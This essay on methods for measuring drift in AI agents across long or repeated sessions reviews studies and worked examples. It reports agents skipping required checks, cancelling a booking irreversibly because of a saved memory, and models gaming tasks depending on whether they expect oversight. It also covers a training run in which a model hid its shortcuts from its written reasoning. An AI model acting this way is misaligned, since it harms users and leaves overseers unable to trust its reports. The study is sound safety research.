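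Researchers can estimate a trend from longer sessions. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment, then recorded whether each function complied. The odds of compliance are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying, so an agent that complies 80% of the time has odds of 4. McMillan estimated that each further function multiplies the odds by 0.944, which is called the odds ratio. Starting from 80%, compliance would fall to about 69% after ten more functions and 56% after twenty. The statistical model gives each session and each task its own starting level, since functions from the same session tend to resemble each other.

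A single odds ratio is accurate only if every step has the same effect, which was not the case in McMillan's data. The ratios per additional function were 1.005, 0.955 and 0.831 in the three tasks long enough to analyse, so the pooled ratio describes none of them well. If compliance started at 80% in each task, ten more functions would take it to 81%, 72% and 39% respectively.

The type of work may also change during a session. Compliance in McMillan's sessions partly recovered near the end, largely because the agent had moved on to types of file in which it had complied all along. A steady agent could also appear to drift if the harder work came later, for instance if the invoice agent always left its most awkward suppliers until last. Saebo and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling the requests in each run.

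### Time to the first violation

Another approach is to record how long each run lasts before its first violation. Some runs end without one, and the researcher doesn't know when they would have failed. Statisticians call these runs censored. The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to conversations of up to ten turns, and counts a failure at the first turn whose safety score drops below a threshold. The estimated share of runs that have not failed by time t is

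S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to t at which any run fails. In each factor, d is the number of runs that fail at that time and n is the number that were still going, without a failure, just before it.

Suppose the wholesaler watches ten sessions. Two of them skip a look-up for the first time at the fifth supplier, so the curve drops to 0.8. Two others run out of invoices after the tenth supplier without skipping a look-up. One of the remaining six skips a look-up at the fifteenth supplier, and the curve drops to 0.8 × 5/6, or about 0.67. Discarding the two short sessions would have given 0.63, and counting them as having no skips through the end would have given 0.70.

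Drift would appear as a rising hazard, which is the probability of failing at a given step among runs that have not failed yet. A falling survival curve is not evidence of drift, because a survival curve can never rise. Survival to step t is the product of (1 − hazard) over all the steps so far (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025, *Time-To-Inconsistency*). An agent with a constant 5% hazard therefore has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a violation, even though it has not drifted.

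Even the hazard can be misleading if some runs are more fragile than others. Suppose half the runs have a 10% chance of failing at each step and half have a 1% chance. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. Fragile runs drop out first, so after 20 steps it is about 2.2%, although no run's chance of failing has changed. This effect could hide a real increase in carelessness.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) shows how much the shape of the curve can vary between models. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Agents running on eight models had 20 steps in which they could wait or take the smaller reward. Across 84,540 runs, agents took it at the first step in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. A few models almost never gave in, others gave in mostly at the start, and two had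 a second rise in failures late in the run. Only this late rise resembles drift. The rules let agents take the reward at any step, so the experiment tests patience more than obedience.

Li and colleagues deal with early failures by keeping only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, then record when it gives in to a user who keeps challenging it. They also tested the common assumption that a given influence multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. The assumption failed for their main measures of how far the conversation had shifted, so a single hazard ratio for a whole run can hide the changes over time that a drift study is meant to detect.

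Survival curves leave out everything after the first violation. In McMillan's study, about two thirds of sessions with the instruction had at least one omission, and in those sessions the median first omission came at the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still complied 55% of the time. A survival curve would treat these sessions the same as sessions in which the agent permanently stopped following the rule.

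### Distance between two patterns of behaviour

Some scores don't require a rule at all. They measure how far an agent's behaviour has moved from some reference, often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities, this is

KL = Σ new × ln(new / old)

where the sum covers every possible action. Suppose that half of an agent's early tool calls were register look-ups, and that the share later falls to 30%. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.08. If the share had risen to 70% instead, the divergence would be exactly the same. A distance of this kind can detect change, but it can't tell an agent that has started cutting corners from one that has become more thorough.

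In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measure drift at each turn as the KL divergence between the tested model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model given the same conversation and the original goal. They do not compare the model's early behaviour with its late behaviour. From these scores, they argue that drift usually levels off rather than growing without limit. In one task, the model rewrites a passage over eight turns as three formal bullet points, while new instructions push it toward a chattier style. In another, models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations.

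To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fit a line to the change in distance from each turn to the next:

change = a + b × current distance

If b is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and on average the distance stops changing at −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a distance of 20.4.

A negative slope is weak evidence for this claim. If the distance just varied at random around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be about −1 even with no force pulling the model back. Three of the six reported slopes are within 0.05 of −1. A distance that keeps growing can also produce a negative slope. If it rose by 1 at every turn, with random variation of standard deviation 5, the expected slope over eight turns would be about −0.86, and the formula would still return a finite level. The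 slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders of the goal is −2.44. Taken literally, this means that the distance overshoots its level by 44% more at each turn instead of settling.

The plain measurements are better evidence. In the customer conversations, the distance stayed within a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered its average by 6% to 12%. This counts against rapid, runaway drift in short conversations, but the result can't be extended to 30 sessions of work. The measure also depends on GPT-4.1 not drifting. If both models drifted in the same way, the distance between them would not grow.

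### Composite indices

An index combines several measures into one number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems of several cooperating agents. It has 12 components in four groups:

ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

Each group's score is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The tool-use group, for example, covers which tools the agents choose, in what order and with what settings. The boundaries group includes the length of outputs and how often a human has to step in. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions each.

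The weights can hide a serious change. If tool use fell to 0 while the other groups stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75, which would not set off the alarm. The tool-use score can also fall because an agent does the same job more efficiently, as when an invoice agent replaces 40 look-ups with one query.

Rath's figures all come from simulation, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems and a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. Rath modelled 847 workflows on the characteristics of real language models and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The results illustrate how the index would behave if agents drifted as the simulation assumes, but they are not evidence that real agents do.

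*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a narrower composite, the Memory Drift Score, which compares paired runs to isolate the effect of a memory. One part measures changes in the agent's next action, including which tool it chooses and the details it supplies. The other measures whether the change affected security or task completion. Having both parts is useful because a different action may be harmless, but the combined score doesn't measure whether the memory saved the agent any effort.

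There is a good case for reporting the parts of a composite drift score separately. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi scores commitment drift (abandoning the plan) separately from binding drift (aiming at the wrong object). Removing the software that stored the plan raised commitment drift from 0 to 1 and left binding drift at 0. An average of 0.5 would have hidden that only one of them changed. In one of the three runs without that software, the system never formed a plan that could serve as a reference, so Arjmandi left the run's score undefined rather than entering a zero, which would have meant perfect adherence.

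## When a rising score shows a pull toward efficiency

A drift score can be accurate without showing whether an agent is pulled toward efficiency. The invoice agent's system prompt only requires it to look up every supplier. The agent can break this rule only by skipping lookups, so every lapse saves effort, whatever its cause. An agent that forgot its instructions at random would produce the same rising curve as one that increasingly preferred to finish early.

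Running the same tasks with the instruction reversed, so that the agent is told to be quick, can distinguish a pull toward efficiency from a general decline in following instructions. A general decline should make the agent start to break the reversed instruction too, whereas a pull toward efficiency should help the agent follow it.

### The reversed-instruction test

Suppose the wholesaler runs two copies of the agent on the same invoices, one with the usual thoroughness rule and the other with a speed rule. Under the speed rule, the agent must approve payments from a fixed list of suppliers and never open the register, so any look-up breaks the rule.

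| Rule | Violations in session 1 | Violations in session 30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every supplier | 5% | 25% | +20 points |
| Never open the register | 5% | 20% | +15 points |

Two effects contribute to each change. Decay raises violations of both rules by the same amount. A pull toward efficiency raises violations of the thoroughness rule and lowers violations of the speed rule. This gives two equations:

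decay + pull = 20

decay − pull = 15

The solution is a decay of 17.5 points and a pull of 2.5 points. A study that tested only the thoroughness rule would have reported 20 points of drift toward efficiency, eight times the actual pull.

Different results for the speed rule would change the conclusion. If violations of that rule had stayed at 5%, decay and pull would each be 10 points. If they had risen to 30%, the pull would be −2.5 points, and the agent would be drifting slightly toward extra checking even though it skipped more look-ups than before.

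A gap between the two rules in session 1 would suggest a standing preference, perhaps from training for brevity, rather than drift.

Saebo and colleagues use this design in their coding experiments, testing each rule alongside its opposite. Each copy needs its own rule from the beginning. If the wholesaler changed the rule in session 15 and the agent kept looking up suppliers, this could be inertia rather than a preference for thoroughness. Menon and colleagues did reverse the goal partway through a run, because they wanted to study how an agent's own record influences it. Their trading agents pursued profit for 15 steps and then had 10 steps to pursue low emissions, with the earlier phase still in the context. Model families differed widely in how far they switched.

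### What the calculation assumes

The two equations hold only if decay and pull add together, the two rules are equally hard to follow, and neither violation rate is close to its limit.

The equations can understate a strong pull because violations of the speed rule can't fall below zero. If decay is 5 points and pull is 20, violations of the thoroughness rule rise by 25 points. Violations of the speed rule should fall by 15 points, but they start at 5%, so they can fall by only 5. The equations then give a decay of 10 and a pull of 15, which is a quarter below the true pull.

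Whether effects add together depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose violations of the thoroughness rule rise from 5% to 15% while violations of the speed rule rise from 30% to 42%. In percentage points, violations of the speed rule rose more (12 against 10), which suggests a small drift toward thoroughness. But the odds of a violation multiplied by 3.4 for the thoroughness rule and by only 1.7 for the speed rule, which suggests drift toward efficiency. This conflict can't arise when both rules start at the same violation rate, so it is worth adjusting the rules in a pilot study until their starting rates match.

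Equal starting rates don't guarantee that the rules stay equally hard to follow. An agent that has lost track of a rule falls back on its default. Suppose that by session 30 the rule has no influence on 39% of the agent's decisions, and that in those cases the agent skips the look-up 56% of the time. In the other 61% of decisions, it makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. It would then break the thoroughness rule in about 25% of cases and the speed rule in about 20%, as in the table. This could happen even if its preference for skipping never changed and decay only exposed it.

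Running a third copy with no rule about look-ups could distinguish these cases. If it skips 56% of look-ups in both session 1 and session 30, the preference is constant, but if the share grows, the preference is growing. The agent's departures lean toward efficiency in both cases, but the wholesaler would need a different remedy for each. Repeating the rule more often should help a great deal if the agent is forgetting it, and perhaps less if the agent increasingly favours speed.

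A pull of 2.5 points is also small compared with ordinary noise. Suppose violation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of s points, early and late rates vary independently, and there are n runs for each rule. The standard error of the pull is then s/√n. With s = 10 and ten runs per rule, the standard error is 3.2 points, which is larger than the pull. Reducing it to half the pull would take 64 runs per rule, or 3,840 sessions in total, since each run is a series of 30 sessions. Detecting a pull of 10 points with the same confidence would take only four runs per rule, although so few runs would give a poor estimate of s.

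### Scattered and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate systematic from unsystematic failure without reversing any instruction. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same programming task.

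This result fits undirected decay better than a growing pull, but it can't rule out a pull, because scattered errors can still mostly go in one direction. If an agent breaks a yes-or-no rule with probability p on a given task, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Variance therefore makes up 75% of the error for an agent that has a 25% chance of skipping each supplier, but none of it for an agent that always skips the same quarter of the suppliers. On average, both agents skip the same number of look-ups and save the same amount of time.

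The split does show whether lapses recur on the same tasks, which helps in finding their cause. An agent that always skips the same ten suppliers may have a note about them, or may be unable to read their names. Scattered lapses are harder to interpret individually. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, found 515 pairings of a model and a task in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. It attributes such failures to randomness in how models choose each token. A single skipped look-up could therefore be due to chance, and only repeated runs can show otherwise.

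### Separating memory from everything else

The reversed-instruction test estimates the direction of the change, but finding its source requires other comparisons. The most useful is to restart the agent with a fresh context and no notes.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without memory. The agent had to deal with an appointment that looked like a duplicate. Without memory, it acted unsafely in none of ten runs. It compared the two bookings, found that they were for different people and left them alone. With a saved note from another chore, it acted unsafely in all ten. It cancelled the appointment at once, and the user's dependant lost the last slot before a deadline. The user had earlier told the agent not to bother confirming the deletion of a scheduled job, and the agent had saved this as a general preference about irreversible actions.

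Removing the note restored the check, so the note caused the lapse. But this note favoured doing less, and a different one could have made the agent more cautious. The wholesaler would learn most by combining the two methods and testing both the thoroughness rule and the speed rule with and without notes.

Clearing an agent's notes also shortens its context, which might itself affect the agent's behaviour. A better comparison replaces the notes with neutral ones of similar length. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) does this for a single memory. An agent inherits six one-line memories about a business with declining results, can open the source records behind two of them, and then chooses among five actions. One memory is about a discount that had lost customers, and its source record forbids repeating the discount. The memory either mentions the loss and the ban or has neutral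 statements in their place.

The experiment also varies which records the agent receives. In one condition it gets the two it asked for, in another it always gets the record about the discount, and in a third it gets a random record instead of the discount record. This design can distinguish an agent that fails to check from one that checks and ignores what it finds, which a count of bad decisions would not do.

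The agent should write its own notes. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents based on six models experience with a tool that had since changed, and recorded whether they read back the stored result after using the tool. Some agents had done the earlier task themselves, while others received a history written by the researchers.

| Source of the earlier history | Agents that read back the result | Success on the new task |
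|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier task | 30% | 46% |
| Written by the researchers, with a read-back step | 84% | 88% |
| Written by the researchers, without that step | 17% | 58% |

The agents largely copied the procedure they were shown. A researcher who wrote tidy notes for the invoice agent would therefore mostly measure the effect of tidy notes. In *Experience Rot*, histories with a read-back step showed only about a fifth of the harm that agents' own experience caused.

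### Keeping tasks and versions comparable

Researchers can give each series of sessions the tasks in a different random order, so that a run of harder invoices isn't mistaken for drift. They can also repeat a set of probe tasks, such as the same 40 invoices after sessions 1, 10, 20 and 30.

An agent with memory may recognise the invoices when a probe is repeated and reuse its earlier answers. To prevent this, evaluators can run each probe with a copy of the agent's notes and then discard the copy. The original notes then contain no trace of the probe, so it does not affect the main series or later probes.

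Researchers also need to keep the model version, harness version and effort setting constant, to avoid changes like those Anthropic made to Claude Code. If a provider won't guarantee a fixed version, researchers can give a fresh agent the probe on the same day as the experienced one. The fresh agent has no accumulated notes, so notes can't explain any change in its behaviour between January and March.

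### Counting sessions instead of steps

The 40 look-ups in a session are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. In one of Saebo and colleagues' conditions, Grok Code Fast 1 broke its rule at all 12 steps of one run and never broke it in the other nine. The violation rate is 10% whether we count steps (12 of 120) or runs (1 of 10), but the standard error is 2.7 percentage points if we count steps and 9.5 if we count runs. The larger standard error reflects the uncertainty in the result much more accurately.

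Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found similar clustering when they asked agents to report which stage a task had reached. For the three systems that did worst mid-task, every mid-task report was wrong in between 44% and 67% of the runs that had at least two such reports. The researchers' own controlled test has 50,400 reporting points from only 12 scenarios, so they treat each scenario as the statistical unit.

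Errors cluster partly because agents often fail to recover from them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely catch and correct their first mistake, which then affects the rest of the run. In about 43% of failed runs, however, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. An average curve can't distinguish sudden failures from gradual ones. If each of 30 agents abruptly stopped checking in a different session, their average would decline smoothly even though no agent declined gradually. Plots of individual runs would show the difference.

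When agents carry memory between sessions, the sessions aren't independent. The unit of analysis should be the whole series of sessions that share a set of notes, so 30 such sessions from one agent count as one case.

### Required and redundant steps

A drop in effort counts as drift only if the agent leaves out something its goal requires. Suppose a probe has four invoices from four suppliers, so it requires four look-ups. In session 1 the agent completes it in 20 steps, and in session 30 it takes 14. There are at least two ways this could happen:

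| | Session 1 | Session 30, learning | Session 30, possible drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Required look-ups completed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Other steps | 16 | 10 | 12 |

A graph of steps per session would look the same in both cases. In the learning case, the agent has dropped six unnecessary steps, such as opening the same purchase order twice. In the other case, it has dropped four of those steps and half of the required checks.

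Even the second case is weak evidence of a pull if it happens only once. An agent that dropped six of its 20 steps at random would lose at least two of the four look-ups 34% of the time and keep all four 21% of the time. Repeating the probe makes it easier to tell random omission from selective omission. An agent that dropped steps at random would keep all four look-ups in five consecutive probes only about once in 2,600 attempts, so an agent that does this is almost certainly protecting its required checks.

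Researchers should decide which steps are required before they see any results, based on the system prompt rather than the agent's habits. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* set a good precedent by fixing its 88 categories of mistake in advance, including ten for mistakes that never occurred. Counting completed checks is also better than counting tool calls, since one query can cover several look-ups.

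*PreAct* (2026) shows how an agent can become faster without losing its checks. Its computer-using agent saves a solved task as a small program and runs that program when the task comes up again, instead of working out every step from scratch. Before saving a program, the agent reruns it in full from a clean state. When it later uses the program, it checks before each action that the screen is in the state the program requires. A study that counted only this agent's steps might report drift toward efficiency, even though the checks make the shorter runs reliable.

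### When a failure of ability looks like a preference

Even a carefully marked omission doesn't show why the agent skipped the step. It helps to distinguish binding drift from commitment drift. An invoice agent with a binding failure still looks up the supplier, but opens the entry for Northgate Paper when the invoice came from Northgate Packaging. With a commitment failure, it no longer intends to look up suppliers at all. Neither failure requires a preference for speed, but the commitment failure would look like saved effort in the log.

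*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* shows that agents can fail to keep a commitment without any change in preferences. Its agents, which played interactive puzzle games, abandoned their plans once they lost the software that stored them, even though the model was the same with and without that software. To measure drift without a stored plan, the system worked out in the background what plan its full version would have made, without showing it to the model. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target.

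This evidence comes from one game with three runs per condition, and no agent completed a level in any of the study's 52 runs. The lack of binding errors is also less informative than it looks, because ordinary code handled the aiming in every condition and the model had little chance to make such errors. The study is perhaps most useful as a warning about measurement. An early bug credited clicks to the wrong object 96 times in one run, which falsely appeared as drift. Automatic checks also invalidated four of the first eight runs, each time exposing a real defect in the system.

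Researchers can test for ability more directly by rerunning the step where the agent lapsed, from the same context but with a small change. If the invoice agent skipped a supplier, they can ask it to look up that supplier. Failure would suggest that it can't do the check. If it succeeds, they can rerun the original step with a reminder of the rule but no direct request. If the agent then looks up the supplier, it had probably lost track of the rule, but if it still skips the check, a real preference for efficiency is more likely.

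Changing the agent's incentives gives further evidence. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines models that meet a task's literal requirements without doing the intended work. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether it could earn partial credit. Inability alone can't easily explain that pattern, since a model that can't do a task should fail whether or not it expects anyone to check.

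Some models notice a constraint and then break it anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did this, sometimes skipping necessary steps "in apparent optimization". In other cases it asked for clarification it did not need, which takes effort. Counting only skipped steps would give a misleading picture of this model, and a reversed rule that penalised needless questions would correct it.

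### Scores taken from the agent's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can offer evidence of a motive, as when an invoice agent writes "I'll skip the register to save time". But a score based on such remarks can mislead, because the number of remarks can change independently of the behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The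 share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 but only about 80 of the later 126, so a score based on admitted shortcuts would have fallen by about a tenth even though the model took more of them. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

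The invoice agent's weights don't change, so it can't learn to keep quiet in this way between sessions. The danger is greater when a study compares two versions of a model, since they may differ in how much they disclose. Memory carried over from earlier sessions could have a similar effect. A note that the manager likes short explanations might make the agent mention fewer skipped checks even if it skips just as many.

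Agents' reports on their own progress have a related weakness, because their accuracy depends on when the agent makes them. In Wang, Wang and Wu's study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the correct stage in over 90% of reports before they began to act, about 88% after they finished, and fewer than 12% while they were working. A drift score based on those reports would rise and fall during every session, even if the agent worked equally well throughout. The register's access log avoids both problems because it records what the agent did.

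### A protocol for a repeated-session study

1. List the required checks and the known redundant steps in advance, and choose the smallest pull that would matter in practice.
2. Write a thoroughness rule and a speed rule. Adjust them in a pilot until agents break both at about the same rate, with enough violations at the start that either rate could fall. Use the variation between pilot runs to decide how many series to run.
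3. Fix the model, harness and effort setting, then randomly assign each series of sessions to the thoroughness rule, the speed rule or no rule.
4. Let every agent work through 30 sessions and write its own notes, with the tasks in a new random order for each series.
5. After sessions 1, 10, 20 and 30, run the same probe tasks three times: with a copy of the agent's notes, with neutral notes of similar length, and with no notes. Keep the results of the probes out of the main series.
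6. Score the logs of what the agent did. Record completed checks, redundant steps and total cost separately, and use the agent's reasoning only to suggest explanations.
7. Replay a random sample of lapses from the same context, first with a direct request for the missing check and then with only a reminder of the rule.
8. Calculate decay and pull with the series as the unit, and publish the uncertainty in both along with a plot of every series. Attribute a growing pull to memory only if it appears with the agents' own notes and is clearly weaker with neutral notes and with none.

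## Trading experiments with two competing goals

Arike and colleagues ran their trading simulation with each of two opposed goals as the system goal, so it resembles the reversed-instruction test. Neither goal is efficiency, but the experiments can show whether agents drift in a preferred direction. They also provide evidence on an agent's tendency to repeat what its context shows it doing, which could affect any goal.

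### The simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues report the finished study in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), the conference version of their technical report. An agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund, Apex Capital, in a simulation where each step is one quarter. It receives a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It can look up the stocks' emissions, buy and sell, view its portfolio and answer emails. In the published examples, analysts expect the polluting stocks to grow by 8% to 11% a quarter and the stocks that absorb carbon to grow by less than 2%, so no single purchase serves both goals.

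In the pressure experiments, the agent also reads complaints about the fund's strategy. When its goal is to cut emissions, for example, a pension fund with $280 million invested in Apex writes that it needs a 7% annual return and can't go on sacrificing retirees' benefits. Employees also send unrelated technical questions as a distraction. No message tells the agent to change its goal. Once the agent has begun to drift, it starts to receive articles praising the fund's new direction. This makes a rising score harder to interpret, because an agent that drifts early gets encouragement that an agent that keeps to its goal never sees.

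Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. They used 20 random seeds, which determined the stocks and messages the agent saw. Each pressure run lasted 30 quarters.

### Drift in both directions

The researchers used a weak prompt that only stated the goal and a strong prompt that also described it as the agent's "one and only goal". The strong prompt included instructions to spend the whole budget on that goal and ignore the other one completely. Under the weak prompt, agents drifted regardless of which goal they were given.

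| System goal | Direction of pressure | Score for drift through actions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Low emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Low emissions | Profit | 0.25 to 0.37 |

With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini finished between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o finished above 0.9. The strong prompt significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals, nearly eliminating it. Sonnet and GPT-4o again reacted most to the wording. Any preference these models had for clean energy was weak enough for a few added sentences to override. They may instead have been filling gaps in a vague job description, since an instruction to maximise profit doesn't obviously forbid a fund manager from listening to investors.

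Part of the weak-prompt scores may come from the prompt alone. Every baseline run used the strong prompt, so these scores compare an agent with the weak prompt under pressure to an agent with the strong prompt and no pressure. An agent that kept cash in reserve because nobody had told it to spend everything would score as drifting even if it ignored every email. A run with the weak prompt and no pressure would have measured this effect, which could be large. In Vaid's experiments with a faulty test, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% cheated in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any teammate's code. Vaid attributed the difference to a single line telling teams that their code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

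Agents drifted further away from profit than toward it, and Arike and colleagues can't say why. The models may have preferred low emissions to begin with, or the environmental messages may have been more persuasive. While designing the experiments, the researchers noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest. The pull toward low emissions, measured as in the reversed-instruction test, is half the gap between a model's two scores, or between 0.07 and 0.34. But that figure includes any difference in the strength of the messages. Saebo and colleagues found that coding agents were more likely to break rules that opposed values such as privacy, which gives some support to the idea that the models' existing preferences caused the difference.

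Agents drifted more readily toward the emissions goal than toward the profit goal, whereas a tendency to save effort would probably have produced the opposite pattern. Choosing stocks for profit takes slightly less work, because the growth forecasts appear in the message that opens each quarter, while the agent has to call a tool to see emissions. The result is only weak evidence against such a tendency, since one call can cover the whole list and a model may recognise a solar company by its ticker. Unspent cash also counts as drift, so some of the drift score could come from agents that traded less.

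### Returning to an earlier goal

In the goal-switching experiments, the system prompt sets low emissions as the final goal but tells the agent to maximise returns until the fund holds $5 billion in assets. The agent must then immediately put all new money into low-emission stocks and sell its polluting ones. It isn't told when to switch, so it has to keep checking the fund's assets. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, or about 2,900 to 91,000 tokens on average, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. They used strong wording throughout and ran the experiment with and without pressure toward profit.

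Agents generally drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for actions stayed at zero in all 240 runs. Arike and colleagues describe its adherence as nearly perfect for more than 100,000 tokens in their hardest setting, a 64-quarter profit phase followed by pressure, but this is true only of its purchases. Its score for inaction in that setting was 0.72, which means that on average at least 72% of its final portfolio was still in polluting stocks.

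Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for actions. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases stayed almost perfectly on target, but it left more polluting stocks unsold as the profit phase grew longer.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. GPT-4o mini often named the competing goal or a mixture of the two. Sonnet named the right goal in all 240 runs, including those in which it didn't sell its polluting stocks, so an agent can describe its goal correctly while failing to carry out part of it. One Haiku agent had clearly not forgotten its instructions, since it recalled both phases in detail before describing the fund as "abandoning environmental constraints entirely". When asked about its goal, one GPT-4o agent noticed polluting stocks that it should have sold, which suggests that a reminder is enough to correct some lapses.

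The 20 runs in each of these conditions are not fully independent, because Arike and colleagues recorded a single profit phase for each agent and started all 20 runs from it. If Sonnet's recording included a remark about holding on to stocks, every Sonnet run would have started with that remark. More recordings, rather than more seeds, would show whether the score of 0.72 is typical.

### Why a longer profit phase led to more drift

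A longer profit phase puts more text between the system prompt and the agent's decisions, gives the agent more examples of its own profit-seeking, and leaves it with more stocks to sell. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects with ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time. The ablations run under pressure didn't include the 64-quarter phase, so they can't explain why Sonnet failed to sell.

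To test the effect of token distance, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message that repeated a single token until it was as long as that phase. Drift fell substantially and rose only slightly with length, except for Haiku's failure to sell. This is fairly good evidence that length alone matters little, although a block of repetition is probably easier to ignore than dozens of turns about trading.

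To test for pattern-matching, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. An agent that copied this pattern perfectly would never call a tool and would get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They call this result only suggestive, and their caution is justified. For each model, they correlated the new scores with the original ones across five lengths of the profit phase. Where they could calculate a correlation, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.89. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only one did. Also, any two scores that both rise with length will correlate, whatever the cause.

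The random strings also produce behaviour quite different from what they are supposed to explain. An agent that imitates gibberish stops trading, and the formulas then count its unspent money and unsold stocks as drift, even though it has only copied the form of its earlier replies without adopting any goal.

**Goal reasoning.** The researchers next swapped records between models to test whether some agents drift less because they remind themselves of the final goal as they work. GPT-4o mini drifted less at every length when it continued from Sonnet's record of the profit phase. Sonnet's score for actions rose above zero when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record, which never happened with its own. But this hypothesis has the least support of the three. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and a large gap between the models remained. The swap also can't separate the effect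 of good reasoning from that of good examples, since Sonnet's record may contain both.

Perhaps the most informative ablation tested whether complex portfolios cause drift. The researchers emptied the agent's context after the profit phase but kept its portfolio and system prompt. Drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase, even though the agent had just as many stocks to sell. The trend must therefore depend on something in the context, and the token-distance result suggests that the context's content matters more than its length. This test used ten runs per condition and applied no pressure.

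Evidence from a different task makes copying more plausible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as they received new words. The researchers rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models stayed almost perfect after 100 turns when the record was correct, so length was not the problem for them, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer resisted the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment tested arithmetic rather than changes of goal, but it isolates the influence of the record much better than random strings do.

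### Newer models and inherited records

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiments with newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking (reasoning the model writes before it acts). With profit as the system goal and a more explicit version of the strong prompt, all the models hardly drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. They ran this test only with pressure toward low emissions, so it can't show whether newer models still drift more easily in one direction than the other.

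Each newer model then took over for ten quarters after a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to profit.

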